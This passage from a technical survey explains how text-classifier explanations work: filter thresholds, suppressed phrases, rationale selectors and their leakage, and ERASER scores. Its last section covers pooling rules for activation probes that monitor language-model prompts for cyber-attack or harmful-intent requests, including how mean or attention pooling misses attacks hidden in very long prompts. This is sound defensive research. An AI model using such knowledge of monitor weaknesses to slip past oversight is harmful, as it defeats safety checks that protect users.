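The rise in accuracy shows that the dropped values matter for some individual reviews. Accuracy can only rise if some predictions change, and for those reviews the values below the thresholds decided the label. The number of such reviews could be much larger than the small net gain. If dropping the values corrected 30 predictions in 1,000 and spoiled 25, accuracy would rise by half a percentage point, but 55 reviews would get a different label.

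Such cancelling is common when engineers compress language models, a process that also alters a network's internal values. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models could have about the same accuracy as the originals even though many answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version on a given task. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The rates may well differ for a small film-review classifier, but accuracy hides changed predictions there in the same way.

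Overall accuracy can also hide the role of one filter. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one unit, the counterpart of a filter, from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. The unit responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that the class that loses accuracy after such a removal is not always the one the unit responded to most. The film-review filter that lost 99.99% of its values could likewise matter for a few unusual reviews.

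### Word scores and families of phrases

A filter three words wide has three slots, each with its own weights for scoring one word. A word's slot activation is its score in its slot, such as 3.62 for "perfect" in "still working perfect".

A word's slot activation doesn't depend on its neighbours, so Jacovi and colleagues could look up the best word for each slot separately. For this filter, the best words form the phrase "saves delight invaluable", which would score 9.0. That phrase doesn't appear in the real reviews, where the filter's best phrase scores only 6.42. On average across the electronics network's filters, the best real phrase scored 30% less than the best possible one. In the best real phrases, at least one slot usually had a low activation.

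One explanation they tested is that a single filter detects several families of phrases, each relying on different slots. They took the phrases that passed a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot activations, using a clustering algorithm that finds the number of groups itself. A positive filter trained on Yelp business reviews had two families:

| Examples | Share of phrases | Average slot activations |
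|---|---|---|
| "was super intriguing", "also well worth" | 83% | 0.75, 1.97, 2.79 |
| "go wrong bringing", "go wrong when" | 17% | 2.87, 2.17, 0.12 |

Yelp reviewers mostly write "go wrong" after "can't" or "won't", so a positive filter has learned to treat it as praise without needing the negation in its window. Someone who didn't know this about the training data would probably think the classifier had made a mistake if they saw "go wrong when" highlighted as a reason for a positive label.

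### Phrases that a filter suppresses

Their other explanation for the low slot activations is that some slots serve mainly to rule words out. An electronics filter gives these scores to four phrases that differ by one word:

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.30 | -1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.30 | -1.88 | 2.80 | 3.22 |
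| is not good | 2.30 | -3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |

"Good" adds 2.80 in every row, but "not" subtracts 3.40. Jacovi and colleagues call the lower three "negative phrases". They find them by searching the phrases below the threshold for ones that differ from a high-scoring phrase by one word.

Some of these phrases score low only because they lack a strong word. In others, a word with a strongly negative score cancels the rest. A phrase belongs to the second group if it would pass the threshold without its negative slot activations. For example, "is not good" would score 5.10 without the contribution of "not".

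A word can suppress a filter's score only if it falls inside the filter's window. In "not a very good phone", the three-word window "a very good" leaves out "not", so the filter may well score it as praise. A correct label then depends on other filters.

A suppressed phrase can affect the prediction even though no filter selects it. Suppose a review reads "the screen is not good but the price is fair", and the electronics filter gives its highest score, 3.0, to "price is fair", so tracing the pooled value back leads to the price. "Is not good" scores 1.70, and lowering that score to zero would change nothing, as guaranteed for discarded phrases. But if the reviewer had written "surprisingly" instead of "not", the phrase would have scored 9.42. That would have made the filter's pooled value about three times as high, which might have changed the label. "Not" therefore causally influenced the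 output, although the pooled phrases don't show it. The guarantee applies to a discarded phrase's existing score, not to edits that would raise it above the maximum.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this effect in general terms and study it in image classifiers. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. With $C$ equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $x$ for the rest of the input, the condition is

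$$f_j(x, C=1) < f_j(x, C=0)$$

Common attribution methods tend to miss such effects because they can only highlight what is in the input. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no snout typical of another breed, but highlighting parts of the picture can't show that such a snout is absent. Similarly, highlighting "is surprisingly good" doesn't show that the score depended on the absence of "not". Methods that read activations after the ReLU also have difficulty because a strongly suppressed neuron and one that detected nothing relevant can both have a value of zero.

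Hesse and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by computing attributions for one class on images from other classes, where the suppressing concept does appear. The search for negative phrases similarly compares a phrase with others from outside the review. However, the code Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg released does not include this search, so its explanations leave out negative phrases.

### One review, explained

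Jacovi and colleagues give two example explanations from a small network with ten filters, trained on electronics reviews. In one, the reviewer complains that the product was not loud, its lights didn't work and it was bad overall. The network labels the review negative. The table lists what each filter selected, with dashes for the blanks the program adds before the first word.

| Class identity | Selected phrase | Slot activations | Total | Above threshold |
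|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | did n't work | 1.21, 0.97, 2.65 | 4.83 | yes |
| Negative | a bad product | -0.45, 3.08, 1.32 | 3.95 | yes |
| Negative | was not loud | -0.33, 2.85, 0.52 | 3.04 | no |
| Negative | sucked was not | 0.98, 0.59, 1.32 | 2.89 | yes |
| Negative | lights did n't | -0.33, 1.12, 1.63 | 2.42 | no |
| Negative | – this product | -0.20, 1.43, 0.51 | 1.74 | no |
| Positive | work overall a | -0.25, 4.05, -0.21 | 3.59 | no |
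| Positive | overall a bad | 2.53, 1.40, -1.16 | 2.77 | no |
| Positive | product sucked was | 0.12, 2.05, 0.10 | 2.27 | no |
| Positive | – – this | 0.38, 0.15, 1.66 | 2.19 | no |

Max pooling selects a phrase for every filter, so the four positive filters each contributed one, including "product sucked was". The thresholds remove all four of these phrases and three of the six from negative filters, leaving three clear complaints. The slot activations show how much each word contributes to a phrase's score. "Bad" contributes 3.08 of the 3.95 for "a bad product", and it lowers a positive filter's score for "overall a bad" by 1.16.

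The shorter list is easier to read, but the original network used all ten values, since each is above zero and passes through the ReLU. The seven phrases the explanation omits make up about 61% of the pooled total. The explanation therefore only approximates how the original network reached its label, although it shows exactly which values the thresholded network would keep.

How much each value mattered to this prediction depends on the final layer's weights. With two classes, filter $j$ moves the result towards its own class by

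$$(W_{c_j j} - W_{c' j})\, p_j$$

where $c'$ is the other class. Say one filter has a pooled value of 2.4, just below a threshold of 2.5, and a difference in weights of 1. Another has a value of 5, well above its threshold of 3, but a difference of only 0.1. The accidental phrase then moves the result by 2.4 and the deliberate one by 0.5. Cheng and colleagues avoid this reversal by dividing up the class score without thresholds, so every pooled phrase gets its share.

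There is still a case for thresholds, because a filter that gives a value of about 2 to almost every review adds to the class score but does little to explain why this review got a different label from others. The division by Cheng and colleagues accounts for the whole score, including this constant background, while a threshold is meant to pick out what is distinctive about one text. To test whether the seven omitted phrases mattered here, one can replace their values with each filter's usual low value and recompute the class probabilities, which takes one pass through the final layer. This is a fairer test than setting the values to zero, which also removes the background.

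That recalculation can't reveal the effect of a suppressed word, because the word's influence depends on what the filter would have scored without it. Measuring that effect requires editing the text. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, trained max-pooling classifiers on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo to find phrases that might lead to censorship. Reading causes directly from the trained filters would require strong assumptions, so they similarly advise researchers to treat the phrases as hypotheses and test them in a controlled experiment, with texts that differ in just one feature. Testing a classifier this way only requires running it again on the edited text. For the electronics review, one could change "was not loud" to "was very loud" and see how far the probability of a negative label falls.

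## Selecting k words before the prediction is made

Highlighting only the phrases above each filter's threshold gives an approximate explanation. Another approach is to build a model that predicts from the highlighted words alone. Its selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, called the rationale, and its predictor receives only the rationale.

### Training both parts together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor at the same time, without any examples of good rationales. Their selector gives each word a probability of being picked, and the program draws a selection at random from these probabilities. If $z_t$ is 1 when it picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the predictor and $y$ the correct answer, the cost of a selection is

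$$\text{cost} = \lVert f(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty for every selected word, and the third adds a penalty each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Because $k$ is not fixed, the number of selected words can vary from text to text, depending on the penalty weight $\lambda_1$. Each word is either selected or not, so no gradient passes through the choice itself. Training instead samples several selections for a text and makes those with a lower total loss more probable.

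"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tested its selector on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the smell rating from praise of the taste. To limit this, the paper used training subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. The test used about 1,000 other reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect each sentence described. The selector picked 7–14% of the words, and 96.3% of the words it picked for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. Picking a similar number of words by attention weight gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

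The selector had clearly found the right topic. But a word can come from the right sentence without affecting the predicted rating, and this test doesn't measure whether the selected words affected it.

### Scoring first and predicting afterwards

Training the two parts together is unreliable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that such models tend to select either the whole text or nothing. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

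1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score every token with that classifier's attention weights or gradients, and keep the top $k$ tokens or the highest-scoring unbroken span of $k$ tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept tokens only.

They set $k$ as a share of the text. It was the average length of the human-marked rationales, rounded to the nearest 10%, or 20% if there were none. The table gives macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts all classes equally, for the top-k version with attention scores. They rebuilt the model of Lei and colleagues with the same kind of language model and limited its rationales to the same length.

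| Task | Share kept | Full text | Lei et al. | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Using gradients instead of attention raised the last FRESH score to 0.66. FRESH also varied less across five random starts on the film-review sentences, scoring from 0.80 to 0.82, while the jointly trained model scored from 0.47 to 0.84.

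A high score from a short rationale doesn't by itself show that the selector chose well. Jain and colleagues also asked people to label film reviews from rationales alone. People labelled 92% of reviews correctly from unbroken FRESH rationales and 84% from random unbroken passages of the same length. Film reviews evidently repeat their verdict so often that almost any long passage reveals it.

### What the guarantee covers

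Write $g$ for the selector, $S$ for the set of positions it picks and $x_S$ for the words there. The prediction is then

$$S = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(x_S)$$

The predictor $f$ receives only the selected words, so changing any other word cannot change the prediction unless it changes the selection. This holds however complex $f$ is, so it is a stronger guarantee than any available for a heat-map over a transformer.

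But $S$ depends on the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the selector picks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the two-part design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. That is true of the predictor, but not of the whole system. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily show why it selected a particular rationale. The guarantee also applies only to their new classifier's predictions, not to those of the original classifier, which read the full text.

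### Selections that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a selector has learned to recognise good and bad reviews, and picks one word from each:

| Review | Selected word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| the film is a triumph | the | positive |
| the film is a mess | a | negative |

Both reviews contain "the" and "a", so neither word gives any information about the film. The predictor has learned that "the" means positive and "a" means negative. Changing "triumph" to "mess" changes the selected word and flips the label. "Triumph" therefore caused the positive label, although it never reached the predictor.

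Joint training can reward such a code. In one beer review, the rationale for the appearance rating was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In the cost function above, those six words add a penalty of $6\lambda_1$, while a single code word adds $\lambda_1$ and could lead to the same prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove a general version for models of this type. If the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature.

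Their clearest experiment used images of handwritten digits. L2X, a jointly trained method from 2018, selected one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. To check whether the selected pixels were informative, they trained a separate model, EVAL-X, on images with half the pixels, on average, removed at random. A random selection can't encode the digit, so EVAL-X had to learn from the pixel values. Given L2X's pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. In the film example, "the" would appear equally often in the good and bad reviews used to train such a model, so the model would be right half the time.

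The beer selectors had probably not settled on an arbitrary code, since the words in such a code need not come from the right sentences. FRESH is also less exposed to this risk, because it does not train its selector to cooperate with the final classifier. Yet that classifier learns from the selected texts, so it can pick up any pattern in how the selector chose them. Another risk arises if the scores measure support for the class that the first classifier predicted. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such explanations can omit evidence against that class and make it look too likely. For example, the selector might keep three words of praise from a mixed review labelled positive and drop two complaints, so that the final classifier sees only praise.

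### Leaving out the word that decides which words matter

A selection can consist entirely of relevant words and still leave out others that matter. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, used reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending determines which adjective describes the film. They told Meta's Llama 3 to judge the sentiment and select every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, so a reader who saw only the selection could conclude that only the adjective mattered.

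Their definition compares two probabilities. A selection encodes the answer if knowing that the selector picked these positions adds information about the label $y$ beyond the words $v$ found there:

$$p(y \mid x_S = v,\ g(x) = S) \neq p(y \mid x_S = v)$$

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses the same comparison to define label leakage. Puli and colleagues give a numerical example with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two correspond to the adjectives, and the third, like the ending, determines which adjective applies. The label matches the applicable adjective 90% of the time, so a predictor that uses the fact that the selector always picks the applicable adjective is right 90% of the time. Without the information in the selector's choice, the first adjective's value allows only 70% accuracy, 20 points less, because that adjective applies in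 half the cases (90% right) and is irrelevant in the other half (50% right).

Jethani and colleagues proposed a fix called REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random selections, as in EVAL-X, and then trains the selector against it. This keeps the predictor from learning a code. In three simulated datasets where one input determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that input, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24–62% of cases. On the digits, REAL-X's predictor was right 93.8% of the time and EVAL-X was right 86.7% of the time. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's selections on chest X-rays well above those of three other methods.

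The repair works less well if $k$ is too small. In the adjective example, one can score each way of selecting by the average log-probability that the selected values alone give to the correct label:

| What the selector picks | Number of inputs | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The ending | 1 | -0.69 |
| Always the first adjective | 1 | -0.61 |
| The adjective that applies | 1 | -0.44 |
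| The adjective that applies and the ending | 2 | -0.33 |

The complete explanation scores best when two inputs are allowed, but when only one is allowed, the best choice is the adjective that applies, which hides the role of the ending. Puli and colleagues found the same in practice. When limited to one input, REAL-X made this kind of selection on at least 80% of simulated examples and on every image in a second test. They propose a score that subtracts a penalty for encoding, but it relies on trained models to estimate the probabilities, and errors in those estimates can distort the score.

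*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that joint training can create a false link between the selected text and the label even when the original data contain none. It uses attacks to find such links and trains the predictor not to learn them. This method outperformed recent methods across six text datasets.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) keep joint training in *Hide&Seek* but change what happens to unselected inputs. Earlier methods usually replaced them with zeros, which can themselves become a signal. For example, if temperature decides which drinks matter for a café's profit, a blank temperature can come to mean "warm". Their method mixes each input with a value drawn at random from the data, using more of the random value for less important inputs. They found no leakage in their experiments on tables, images and gene data. The strict guarantee against leakage requires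 random values that fit the selected ones, but they draw each value independently. A predictor could probably spot random words in a sentence much more easily than a random temperature in a table, so the result may not hold for text.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many rationales come from an ordinary classifier that read the whole text, so the guarantee doesn't apply. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales marked by people, proposed two measures for this case. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class $j$, and $r$ the rationale:

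$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness applies the removal test to all the selected words at once, using probabilities instead of log probabilities, and a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how much the probability drops when only the selected words remain, so a low value is good despite its name.

Both depend on $k$. In this made-up case, a classifier gives "superb acting and moving finale" a probability of 0.95 of being positive:

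| k | Selected | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | superb, moving | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 5 | all | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

At $k=1$, "superb" seems to matter little because "moving" can replace it. At $k=5$, every method would get the same scores, no matter how badly it ranked the words.

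DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. They also report averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which makes the result less dependent on a single cutoff. On a task of checking claims against source texts, the tokens with the highest attention weights mattered little more than random ones. The averaged comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention weights and 0.034 for random scores, and their sufficiency was the same. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.212.

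The scores also depend on how the classifier handles incomplete texts, which differ from its training texts. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) finds that sufficiency captures the effect of the words outside the rationale. This follows from the formula, which removes those words. A poor score may thus mean that the classifier needs context, even if the rationale contains the main evidence.

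The scores can even be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a step that detects whether the input is a full text or one of the test's shortened versions and changes the output accordingly. On the medical-trial data, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.13 to 0.61, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2.

### Choosing k for each text

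Selecting a fixed share of the words can cut a rationale off in the middle. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, give the example "It's just incredibly dull", where a limit of 20% keeps only "incredibly". With a limit of 40%, their method selected "incredibly dull".

One method ranks the tokens, masks the top one, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum, and measures how far the classifier's output moves from the original each time. The $k$ with the largest change becomes the length of the rationale. On four datasets, this shortened the average rationale from 20% of the text to 15–16%, or from 10% to 7% where the maximum was lower. Comprehensiveness rose or held steady in most comparisons, but sufficiency usually fell. The gain in comprehensiveness is partly due to the method choosing $k$ by nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness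 measures. The method also requires many runs of the classifier, though masking tokens in steps of 2% of the text made it about seven times faster on long texts.

Choosing $k$ from the scores themselves takes less computation. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) does this because agreement between methods depends on $k$: as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence, any two methods select almost the same tokens. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines the rule by setting $k$ to the number of peaks, which are scores higher than their neighbours and above the average for the text. In the eight-word film review used earlier to explain k-max pooling, the average filter score is 0.925, and only "superb" (4.0) and "moving" (3.8) are peaks. The rule therefore gives $k=2$ and drops "finale",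 which k-max pooling with $k=3$ had kept. The rule doesn't test the scores, so if they don't reflect the classifier's behaviour, neither will the chosen $k$.

These methods have not replaced fixed targets. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains a selector and a predictor with a penalty for missing a target share of selected tokens, which the user still sets by hand. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applied the flexible method of Chrysostomou and Aletras, and another that learns which parts of a text to mask, to a classifier of European Court of Human Rights decisions. Legal experts disagreed with the rationales. This could be because the methods picked the wrong passages, or because they correctly showed that the classifier relies on passages a lawyer would consider irrelevant.

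## Pooling token scores inside language models

Rationale methods select words from the text. Developers also pool scores computed from a language model's internal vectors, for instance to detect when a user asks for help with a cyber attack. A second language model could check every conversation instead, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can double the cost.

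A probe uses much less compute because it is a small classifier that takes as input the vectors the monitored model has already computed. It gives each token a score, and a pooling rule turns the scores into one verdict on the whole text. The highest-scoring tokens may not be the reason for that verdict.

### From token vectors to one score

If $x_t$ is the vector at token $t$ in some layer of the model, a linear probe computes

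$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

Training on labelled texts sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$, while the language model stays unchanged. The arithmetic is the same as for a convolutional filter one word wide. Because the labels apply to whole texts, and usually nobody marks which tokens make a conversation harmful, training compares the label with the pooled score. The pooling rule therefore also affects which tokens the probe learns from.

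These are the main rules for a text of $T$ tokens:

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ |
| Last token | $z_T$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \bar z_t$, where $\bar z_t$ is the mean of the $M$ scores ending at $t$ |
| Softmax weighting | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, where $a_t = e^{z_t/\phi} \big/ \sum_s e^{z_s/\phi}$ |
| Attention weighting | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, where $a_t = e^{m_t} \big/ \sum_s e^{m_s}$ |
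| Top-k mean | the mean of the $k$ highest $z_t$ |

In softmax weighting, the temperature $\phi$ controls how much the highest scores dominate. The pooled score is close to the maximum token score when $\phi$ is near zero and close to the mean when $\phi$ is very large. Attention weighting computes each token's weight $m_t$ with a second set of learned parameters, so a token with a high score can have a low weight.

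Of three made-up texts with eight tokens each, the first has a single spike (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second has a run of moderate scores (0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0), and the third has the same moderate scores spread out (3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0).

| Rule | Spike | Run | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means, $M=4$ | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
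| Softmax, $\phi=1$ | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Softmax, $\phi=5$ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Top-k mean, $k=4$ | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

With an alarm threshold of 2, the maximum flags all three texts and the mean flags none. The top-4 mean does not flag the spike, and the maximum of rolling means flags only the unbroken run.

### Short conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared all of these rules except the top-k mean. They trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those asking for medical advice. The probes used vectors from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, and the six test datasets came from other sources. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one.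 Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Attention weighting did best overall, slightly ahead of softmax weighting and the mean. It averaged more than 0.95 on the development datasets, though softmax weighting was slightly better on the test sets. Last-token reading was consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means (over 40 tokens) nearly matched the top three rules on a set of medical dialogues but were less reliable elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, and only the top three rules use every token. In the medical dialogues, a few specific words may be enough to indicate the stakes.

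In one of their examples, the probe labelled a request that mentioned a "jammer" as low-stakes. "Jammer" had the highest score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention weights, so highlighting tokens by score would pick out different words than highlighting them by weight. A token's direct contribution to the pooled score is the product $a_t z_t$. Because the weights add up to one, "research" can also lower the pooled score just by taking weight away from "jammer".

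### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained mostly on short ones and tested on prompts padded with computer code to around 900,000 tokens. They inserted a harmful request into some of these long prompts.

| Pooling | Missed attacks | False alarms on harmless prompts |
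|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention weighting in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum in training and use | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean fails because the attack is a small part of the text. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score -1, the mean is -0.9993, almost the same as without the attack. Attention weighting has a similar problem. If one token's $m_t$ is 10 higher than all the others, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2.4% among 900,000.

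Taking the maximum token score doesn't dilute an attack, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would trigger one 59% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum makes isolated spikes less likely to trigger an alarm, while a short harmful passage can still stand out. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea of taking a maximum over windows to the convolutional classifiers of Collobert and Kim.

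Training a probe with the pooling rule it will use can reduce false alarms, but not reliably. In the third and fourth rows, doing so cut them from 43.97% to 7.76%. These probes have several heads, and each takes its own maximum, much as each convolutional filter does. A version with 20 heads, also trained with the maximum, gave false alarms on 82.14% of the harmless prompts.

The probes differ in more than pooling, because the mean probe is linear while the others first pass each vector through a small neural network. Still, the differences on long prompts are too large to ignore. They are compatible with the good results for attention weighting in McKenzie and colleagues' study, which used much shorter texts. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention weighting did very well on public datasets where the training and test texts were alike. Training it on long prompts also solved most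 of the problem, but took 22 times the resources.

### Technical words and false alarms

A probe for harmful intent can confuse a biologist with someone planning an attack, because both may mention toxins. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax and maximum pooling make this worse, because a few technical words can dominate the probe's score. In their example, a probe trained with softmax weighting flagged a request from a novelist who wanted a name for a fictional disease and suggested "Neo-Ebola".

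They first average the scores in every window of 16 consecutive tokens, and then average the eight highest window means:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=0}^{15} z_{t-j}, \qquad z_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top } 8} \bar z_t$$

Eight windows gave better results than four or sixteen. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. The scores are log-space AUROC in percent, which covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lowest ones.

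| Pooling in training | Biology: Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 | Chemistry: Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of attention-weighted windows | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
| Softmax weighting of windows | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Mean of the top 8 windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |

The top-8 mean scored 12 to 17 points higher than softmax weighting in biology but only one or two points higher in chemistry, where results varied by up to about three points between training runs. The maximum of attention-weighted windows, which did well on long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests, came last in five of the six columns.

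For their main result, He and colleagues combine pooling with a training penalty for uneven scores within harmless conversations. They report that, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, this combination increases the share of harmful ones it catches by 35.55%. That figure is probably in percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they also report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. Pooling alone accounts for 13.48 of those 16.80 points.

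It is less clear why the rule helps. He and colleagues say it requires several windows to support a verdict, but neighbouring windows overlap, so a single token can still set the pooled score. One token can appear in 16 windows. If it scores 32 and everything around it scores 0, each of those windows has a mean of 2. The top-8 mean is then also 2, the same as the maximum of the rolling means.

The top-8 mean is used only in training. When the finished probe monitors a conversation, it smooths the window means with a running average, so the eight highest windows do not show how it produced its output. The version trained with softmax weighting uses the same running average, so the improvement must come from the learned weights $w$.

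Probes still raise false alarms. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that put alarming biological terms into crossword clues, translations and similar tasks. Every probe did worse on these than on the usual biology tests, though the combined method still beat softmax weighting by 1.53 points of ordinary AUROC with Llama 3.1 and 2.66 with Qwen3. Most probes also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

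On the six general datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, the combined method was the best probe in only three of 18 combinations of dataset and model. These were ToolACE, a set of conversations involving software tools, with Llama 3.1 and with Qwen3, and a mental health dataset with Gemma 2. According to He and colleagues, the combined method trails the strongest alternative by at most 1.4%, but in their scores for the individual datasets, it averages 2.4 to 4.4 points below attention weighting. Even the plain mean did better on average with all three models. These conversations are about 300 tokens long, compared with 3,000 for the weapons-related ones, and He and colleagues think the shorter length and looser definitions of "high-stakes" explain the weaker results.

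### The last token or the maximum

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the maximum. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether probes in three language models could tell true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. The maximum had a lower AUROC than the last token on both tasks in all three models, by 0.043 to 0.101. The mean was slightly worse than the last token for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, but the sentiment differences were not statistically significant.

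In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) classified sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they dealt with environmental, social or governance topics. The most accurate probe used the maximum for social and governance topics and the last token for environmental ones, though the differences were often small. With Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on social sentences was 92.2% using the maximum, 91.1% using the mean and 90.3% using the last token. On environmental sentences, it was 95.1% using the last token and 95.0% using the maximum.

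Differences in how the probes were trained probably explain much of the disagreement. Sadeghi and Becker learned $w$ from last-token vectors and then applied it to every token. They note that their result shows only that such a probe doesn't transfer to other positions, and that one trained on all positions might do better. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of pooling.

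Hazenoot and colleagues also pool the vectors before the probe scores them. With mean pooling and a linear probe, pooling before or after scoring gives the same result. But max pooling of vectors usually takes the largest value in each dimension separately, so the pooled vector can combine values from many tokens, in which case there is no single highest-scoring token to highlight.

Last-token reading may have done better here than in McKenzie and colleagues' tests because of the prompt. Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence into a question about the topic, often ending in "Final answer:", so the last token's vector comes just before the model answers.

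The most accurate pooling rule for deciding whether a topic is present isn't necessarily the best for measuring how much of it there is. In a test on ten-sentence paragraphs built with varying numbers of sentences on a topic, the rank correlation between that number and the probe's score was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean and 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever rule had been most accurate in validation. This fits Kalchbrenner and colleagues' objection that max pooling ignores repetition.

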